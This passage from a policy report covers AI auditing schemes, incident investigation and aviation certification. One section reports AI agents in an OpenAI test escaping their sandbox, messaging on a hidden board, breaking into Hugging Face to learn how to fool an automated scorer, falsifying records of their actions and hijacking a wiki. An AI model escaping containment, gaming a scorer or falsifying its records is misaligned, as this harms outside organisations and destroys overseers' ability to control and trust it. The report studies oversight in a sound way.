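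Under Ball's scheme, a legislature would create a government commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. In a federal version, the commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with members chosen by Congress and the president. Ball wants the commission to judge applicants on technical ability alone, and he would not give it broad power to write rules.

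Each private body then publishes its own safety and security standards. Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer from the first section, picks one of these bodies and meets its standards. The body certifies Larch and audits it once a year to check that it still complies. The audit covers the whole company, including models that Larch uses only internally. Ball prefers auditing the company to regulating one model at a time because developers now change their models almost weekly.

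In return, Larch gains a safe harbour from tort liability for its customers' misuse. Tort law lets people sue for damages when a wrongful act injures them or harms their property. If a fraudster used Larch's model to empty pension accounts, the victims could sue the fraudster but not Larch, unless Larch had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They could also sue Larch if the model had escaped from a test and stolen the money by itself, because that would not be misuse by a customer. Larch would remain subject to other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

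Larch can lose this protection in two ways. The private body can revoke it if Larch breaks the standards. The commission can also revoke the private body's licence for negligence, for example if the body ignored violations. Every developer the body had certified would then lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Ball includes this collective penalty to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers choose the most lenient regulator. A careful company would avoid a lax regulator because it could lose its own safe harbour over another client's accident. However, the penalty may be too harsh to use. With only a handful of frontier developers, one private regulator might certify half of them. Revoking its licence would expose all of those companies to lawsuits at once, so the commission might well issue a warning instead. Ball himself calls the penalty a blunt instrument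 and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct.

### Should certified developers escape liability?

Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. A power company may have to pay if its badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it over a crime committed with its electricity. He argues that general-purpose AI will have so many uses that making developers pay for every misuse would be almost like making them pay for everything people do with intelligence.

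Ball also thinks courts are poorly suited to writing safety standards. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, and the order in which they consider problems depends on who sues. Lawyers tend to pursue the richest defendant, who may not be the most culpable. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

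The comparison with electricity is imperfect because AI developers have more control over misuse than a utility has. A power company can't tell whether a customer is running a hospital or a fraud, but a developer that runs its own model can read requests and refuse some of them, as Anthropic does with its classifiers. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to use that control. Under Ball's scheme, this pressure would have to come from the private body's standards, so the quality of the body matters more.

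Ball offers weaker versions of the safe harbour for legislators who find it too generous. It could apply only below a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Alternatively, the developer could receive a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court assumes it took reasonable care unless the person suing proves otherwise. Ball concedes that some companies would probably not join for this smaller reward.

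### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's idea. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. According to the legislative digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have required the attorney general to designate private certifying bodies for three years at a time. Developers of certified models would have received the rebuttable presumption in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

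Legislators then removed the presumption and added a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's description of a later version of the bill, the commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors, one for compliance with the law and one for practices well above the legal minimum. The legislature also removed the commission before passing the bill.

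Governor Newsom signed a pared-down SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending them that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, cybersecurity lapses and other failings.

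Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. A developer that does may pay it at "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any changes to its funding, but the act does not require anyone to publish audit findings.

Developers now gain little from an audit. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer may still want that evidence, but one that suspects it has a problem has a reason to avoid an audit, because opposing lawyers could ask to see the findings.

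Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The two laws give California some control over who can claim state recognition as an auditor, though developers don't have to take part in the system.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois took the opposite approach and required audits without first deciding who is qualified to do them. Its SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. The act resembles California's and New York's in most respects, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires an independent audit.

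The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The requirement covers the same developers as the heaviest duties in California's SB 53. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

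The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published with parts blacked out. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, where it has departed from the requirements and how good its internal controls are. Internal controls are a company's own procedures for making sure staff follow the rules, such as requiring a second person's approval to switch off a safeguard. The report must disclose the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

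Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain each kind of redaction as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for the report are also entitled only to a redacted version, so the developer decides, at least at first, how much of the report's criticism the state reads.

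A bad report carries no penalty by itself, and the developer does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, and the report may provide the evidence. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties.

The main limitation is that the auditor compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. If Larch's framework called for a yearly weapons test, the auditor could confirm that Larch had run it. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether once a year is often enough. A company with a weak framework could therefore receive a better report than a company that set itself demanding rules and broke one.

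Legislators worried about who would do the audits. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that an early draft would have let even his next-door neighbor do them. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments the following week clarified who qualifies. An auditor must now have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The state keeps no list of approved firms, however, so the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

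MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. California's criteria for auditors are due the same day the Illinois duty begins. Illinois developers could use California's list once it exists, but it will probably arrive too late for the first round of audits.

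### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

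An AI company could make its auditor more independent by having a committee of outside directors hire the auditor, as companies do for financial audits. Managers then couldn't dismiss an auditor who finds a problem. But the directors still answer to the company's owners, and under the accord no court can punish a company for ignoring its auditor.

On 4 October Trump created a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. These four, none of whom comes from CAISI, report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are to consult AI companies,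 consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

The task force would be an awkward supervisor for the companies' audits, because Trump told it both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. If an auditor recommended delaying a model, those two duties would conflict. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." He has no background in the technology industry, but he knows auditing from the government's side because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term.

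Ferguson's membership could matter because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised an audit it never had might face a case, even though the accord itself is unenforceable.

### Embedded evaluators and federal licensing

Two of the signatories had already promised closer scrutiny from embedded outside evaluators, as Dario Amodei proposed in his September essay. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

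An evaluator who works inside a company can watch decisions as the staff make them. A yearly audit mostly covers past decisions, and customers may have moved on to a newer model by the time the report appears. However, embedded evaluators may come to see the staff as colleagues and start making allowances for them. Because the pledges are voluntary, each company can also choose which evaluators to admit and ask them to leave. The value of embedding evaluators depends largely on whether they may publish findings that the company dislikes.

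According to Transformer, one part of the June 2026 draft of the federal Great American AI Act would have moved CAISI out of NIST and had it license and oversee the organisations that audit models. Developers would have needed a licensed auditor, but they could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. This would have combined the Illinois requirement with something like California's approval of auditors. Transformer suggested that Congress might return to the licensing scheme after the November elections.

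The texts and public accounts of the four main schemes give these answers about their auditors:

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Developer, from licensed bodies | Probably the developer, since the bodies compete on cost | No fixed rule | Possible loss of the liability protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | State and public, with redactions | A fine, if the attorney general proves a breach |
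| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | No duty to publish | No set penalty |
| White House Accord | Company | Company | The company, at least | No legal penalty |

The draft federal act would have left the choice to the developer as well, within the group of firms that CAISI had licensed.

### The experiment in Gujarat

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to please that company. Rules against fees that depend on the result, such as those in Illinois and California, remove only the most direct incentive, because a developer can still pay the agreed fee for a harsh report and hire a different auditor the next year.

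Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $5 million from keeping a developer as a client, and losing its licence would cost it $30 million. If the firm cared only about money, it would gain by softening a report to keep the client whenever the chance of being caught was below one in six. If nobody re-checks its audits, the chance may be far lower.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required many factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which measured their air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly.

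The researchers divided 473 factories into two groups at random. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent separate technical teams to repeat some of the measurements without warning the auditors.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

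Auditors under the old system falsified many readings. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Audit firms that worked in both groups also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

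Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had good reason to, because Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that polluted heavily and now had figures it could trust.

### How much of this the AI schemes copy

None of the schemes for AI assigns auditors at random or pays them from a central fund. They come closest to meeting the condition that audits be re-checked. Ball's commission would audit the private bodies before renewing their licences, and California's agency can suspend an organisation for failing to follow proper standards, but neither scheme requires a second team to repeat part of an audit and compare the results. Illinois has a public authority that can act on a report, as Gujarat did, but the maximum fine is tiny for a large developer and the authority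 can't shut a model down.

AI audits won't necessarily be as dishonest as Gujarat's were. A factory's customers probably never read its pollution audit, but a bank that buys an AI system may care a lot about the developer's. Ball relies on this point when he argues that certification could be worth more to developers than avoiding a government fine. Auditors who want business from careful developers would then have to protect their reputations. This works only if outsiders eventually learn which audits were wrong, and they will rarely learn that from redacted reports.

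AI audits are also harder to re-check. A second team in Gujarat could take another reading from the same chimney, but no instrument measures whether a company's internal controls are adequate, and two honest auditors could disagree about it. A regulator could start by re-checking the parts of an AI audit that have definite answers, such as how many employees could access the model's weights or what score a model got on a particular test.

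Random assignment would meet more resistance. A developer will not want an unfamiliar firm looking at secrets worth billions of dollars, particularly if the firm also audits its rivals. Drawing an auditor at random from a short list of vetted firms would reduce this worry, as would the on-site reading rules in Illinois. A government can't learn from the experiment how much it would lose by leaving out random assignment, because the researchers changed the assignment, the payment and the re-checks all at once.

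### The overseer of American accountants

The United States tried a milder remedy for its financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Until then, accounting firms had largely policed one another. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body supervised by the SEC, to inspect the auditors of companies that sell shares to the public.

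Under the same law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of outside directors hires the auditor, and the auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to the company it audits. The company still chooses and pays its auditor. The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from the work. In the terms used for the AI cases, this was a takeover of auditor oversight, while the audits stayed private.

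Inspection has not made the audits reliably good. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, although they pick many risky ones. Audit firms have also tried to evade the inspections. Former PCAOB employees helped the accounting firm KPMG obtain secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise those files in advance. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

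The licensing scheme in the draft Great American AI Act is the closest AI counterpart to the PCAOB, with CAISI as the inspector. CAISI would need a different source of money to do the job well. Its money comes from a small sum from Congress and a loan, while a levy on listed companies and brokers gave the PCAOB a budget of nearly $400 million in 2025. The PCAOB covers audits of thousands of companies, so an inspector of AI auditors could manage with much less. Illinois already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of running its act, and a legislature could fund re-checks the same way.

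## Investigating AI incidents

Unlike auditors, who visit on a schedule, investigators come in after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices and tells them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. Much of what the public knows about the breach comes from the two companies and from three researchers whom OpenAI invited in.

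### How the breach came to light

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models escaped, and from 11 to 13 July they gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the attack.

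Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruders had reached its data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced the breach to their own agents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack (arithmetic) |
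|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents messaging each other and reaching the internet | More than 40 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents cause an outage | 6 before |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 after |
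| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with outside investigators | 18 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish separate reports | 46 after |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although a team had seen some of it in May. The leaders closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

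### Investigation by invitation

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The company gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and they questioned nine of its researchers.

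They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, which was that the agents were searching for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would reject any they had obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer apparently made no such check. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have stopped the attack. Removing the impossible tasks might have helped more. The test designers estimated that agents could not solve 30 to 40 percent of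 the tasks in the intended way. The agents stuck on those tasks were usually the ones that looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added by OpenAI. The questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, or how well OpenAI had investigated it and planned to prevent another. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

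OpenAI could also delete any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This pressure affected some of their decisions about drafting and editing, although they stand by their findings.

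Three people could not have read all the evidence. If each agent's record averaged a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), one person would need roughly 30 years of full-time reading to get through them, and many records were several times longer. The investigators therefore handed most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

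According to The Decoder, METR has said that for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, so they could try to reproduce the behaviour, and to search the training data for earlier signs of it. METR's investigators could do neither in this case. After the breach, OpenAI had blocked access to the main model, even for its own researchers. For subjects outside the agreed scope, the public relies mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's technical findings, but it did so as OpenAI's adviser. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

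Still, no law obliged OpenAI to let anyone in, and it shared more data when the investigators pointed out gaps.

### What developers have to report

Two of the laws described earlier, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, already require developers to report certain incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them |
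| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in the 24-hour case | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

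California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four kinds require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

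Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the breach did not cause the required kind of harm, and the law excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking ability, whereas the fourth category covers deception of the developer, and many of the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The state could still have decided that these attempts did not show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, but the fact that they happened during a test is not enough to exclude them.

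Even with a wider definition, the public might have learned nothing. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain incident reports through a public records request. The office shares them with legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, and will publish its first summary in 2027. The reporting deadline also runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI would have had until 4 August, long after it announced its role.

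Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI's leaders had opposed it. Since the summer, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The European Commission argues that the AI Act applies once a model escapes from testing. In this case, that argument depends on Hugging Face having customers in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* describes another option, treating the breaches as failures of risk assessment during the companies' internal research. This is probably the safer argument, because the act requires developers to assess the risks of both developing and selling a model.

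Officials had less reason to complain about notification. They said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This implies that OpenAI told officials about its role within about a day of tracing the attack.

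A second OpenAI case went less well. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. Reuters linked the company to the takeover in September, more than 90 days later. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after journalists found out.

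Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The official inquiries

The European inquiry has gone furthest. The EU gave the AI Office a 38-person enforcement team at the end of July, according to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the Commission judged them inadequate and made formal requests. In a second round, it asked how many incidents had occurred, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission had the replies by 24 November but declined to publish the number of incidents. It has not yet decided whether to open formal proceedings.

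In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, so the companies can't simply decline it as they could a request from METR. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists documents about security incidents and safeguards among the material the agency wants, along with marketing and privacy policies. The agency reportedly also plans to question the companies' top executives. It has not announced any results.

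Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI in September, which also has no published result so far. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating too. Townhall reports that the president's Super Intelligence Force is to review how companies notify federal agencies of breaches.

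These public inquiries add to the private ones without replacing them. The FTC and the Commission can compel answers, which OpenAI's invited investigators could not do, but they are looking for broken rules. The FTC is asking whether the companies misled or harmed consumers, and a company could be honest with its customers while its agents attacked someone else. Criminal law also fits poorly, because the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional break-ins and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI still does the work of explaining why the breach happened. It found and kept the evidence, chose the outsiders who could see it and decided what they could publish.

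### An accident board for AI

In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. Congress made the board independent of the Transportation Department in 1974, partly so that it could criticise the regulator. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take charge of the wreckage, copy records and subpoena witnesses. The board publishes its evidence and conclusions about the cause. It can't fine anyone or change a rule, but the Transportation Department must reply to its recommendations within 90 days.

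With the same powers, a board could have started the Hugging Face inquiry with the May warnings and followed them to the leaders who missed them in July. It could also have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records at once. The agents had gained deep access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, but the company did not copy the message board until the 20th, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that agents had altered it. A board that could return without an invitation would also have less reason to worry about offending the company it was investigating.

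It would also be useful for the investigator to be independent of the regulator. If the EU AI Office had accepted a developer's safety framework and the developer then had an accident, the office would be judging its own decision if it investigated. Government testing institutes have a similar problem when a model they tested causes harm. Testers may also have accidents themselves. According to Punto Informatico, the incidents that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen listed in October included some at independent evaluators.

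The strongest objection to an AI board is that hardly anyone is available to staff it. The NTSB employs about 400 people and draws on a long-established profession of accident investigators. AI has no such profession, and the few people who could do the job can earn far more at a developer. The NTSB partly solves its own staff shortage by using engineers from manufacturers and airlines, who work under its investigators. It does not let lawyers or insurers take part. An AI board could borrow specialists from companies that had no part in an incident, though they would be studying a competitor's secrets. It would also need a lot of computing power, and preferably a model from someone other than the company under investigation.

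Compulsion might also make people less candid. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but those researchers might say less to a government official with a subpoena. Aviation law reduces this risk by barring the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages. When the evidence includes working methods of attack, an AI board would have to keep some findings secret or delay publishing them until companies had fixed the flaws.

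A small board seems feasible despite these difficulties. Three people learned a good deal in six days, and a few dozen people with legal powers could investigate the handful of most serious cases each year. The legal powers matter more than staff size, because a board that could investigate only when invited would be in much the same position as METR.

The board would also have to learn about incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a developer may be the only one who could know that its agents have escaped, and in July OpenAI did not know that its own had. Rules would therefore have to require developers to report escapes during testing, even when nobody is hurt, and to meet a minimum standard for monitoring, so that they couldn't avoid reporting escapes by failing to look for them.

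## Aircraft certification: from the regulator to the manufacturer and partly back

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, but it relies heavily on manufacturers' employees to do the checking. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA took back some of this work from Boeing. By July 2026, it had returned the most visible part to Boeing.

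### What certifying an aircraft involves

An airliner needs several approvals before it can carry passengers. The FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. It issues a production certificate when it accepts that the factory can keep building aircraft that match the design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before the manufacturer can deliver it.

Approving the design takes the longest. Boeing applied for approval of the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which list the rules for each part of the aircraft and explain how it will show compliance. Its engineers then run the tests and calculations. Someone with the FAA's authority must examine the results and formally find that they satisfy each rule.

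For a system such as the flight controls, the engineers also assess what would happen if it failed and rate the result on a scale from "minor" to "catastrophic". A failure rated "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, must have a probability of no more than about one in 10 million per flight hour. A system with a low rating needs less backup and usually gets less attention from the FAA.

Because the MAX was the latest version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, the rules required Boeing to prove the safety of only the parts that had changed and the parts those changes affected. Some of the standards that applied to the MAX dated from 1967.

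### From individual designees to a company unit

The FAA had used manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years by the time of the crashes, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the older arrangement, the FAA itself chose individual engineers to serve as designees. Boeing paid them, but they dealt directly with FAA staff.

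In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and it had fully introduced it by 2009. The FAA now authorises a company, which runs a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. Under the 2005 rules the company also chose the unit's members, who might spend part of the week designing a system and part deciding, on the government's behalf, whether a colleague's system met the rules. The FAA decides which findings to hand over and can take any of them back. In this report's terms, the ODA is a delegation.

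The FAA had practical reasons to delegate. It has few engineers, and the people who know a new aircraft best usually work for the company that designed it. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400, compared with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. According to the House committee, the FAA also delegated more as aircraft became more complex. Delegation also saves time, because a manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a government engineer to read every document.

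### Forty-five overseers

After the second crash, the FAA asked a panel of specialists, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. A former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board led the panel, and its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), includes the best figures on capacity.

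Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, or about one for every 33 members of the unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of those may have been recent recruits. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. They had to audit the unit and also make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself, which left them less time for each job.

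The overseers needed enough experienced people to recognise which parts of the unit's work deserved a closer look, but they could be a smaller group than the unit because they were not supposed to repeat all its work. The panel concluded that staff shortages may have left too few specialists involved in the MAX, and that some of the engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

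No single figure shows how much of the MAX's certification Boeing did itself. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit approve about 40 percent of the certification plans, and it handed over more as the project went on. The panel did not see this as common practice at other manufacturers. The wider system also depended on delegation. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that designees of all kinds, including the doctors who examine pilots, performed more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification activities.

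### How the flight-control software got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control.

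Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep, high-speed turns. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable handling near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing did not reassess what would happen if this version failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

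The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's new low-speed role. It sent the FAA only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late for the agency to influence the design, and kept the detailed assumptions in internal documents.

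Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached them in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. Its members believed that specialists who understood the whole system would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail the pilots move with the control column.

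Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so by then it would have moved a little over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The four seconds came from the FAA's guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The panel found no studies to support the figure, and research on airline pilots had shown much slower reactions.

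Boeing had its own evidence from a simulator session in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. No rule required them to tell the agency, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

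The panel also questioned how Boeing calculated that a hazardous MCAS failure was rare enough. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by the chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, which it put at one in 1,000. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of one in 10 million (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000). The panel considered this a misuse of the one-in-1,000 figure, which was meant to help select flight tests.

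### Where the pressure entered

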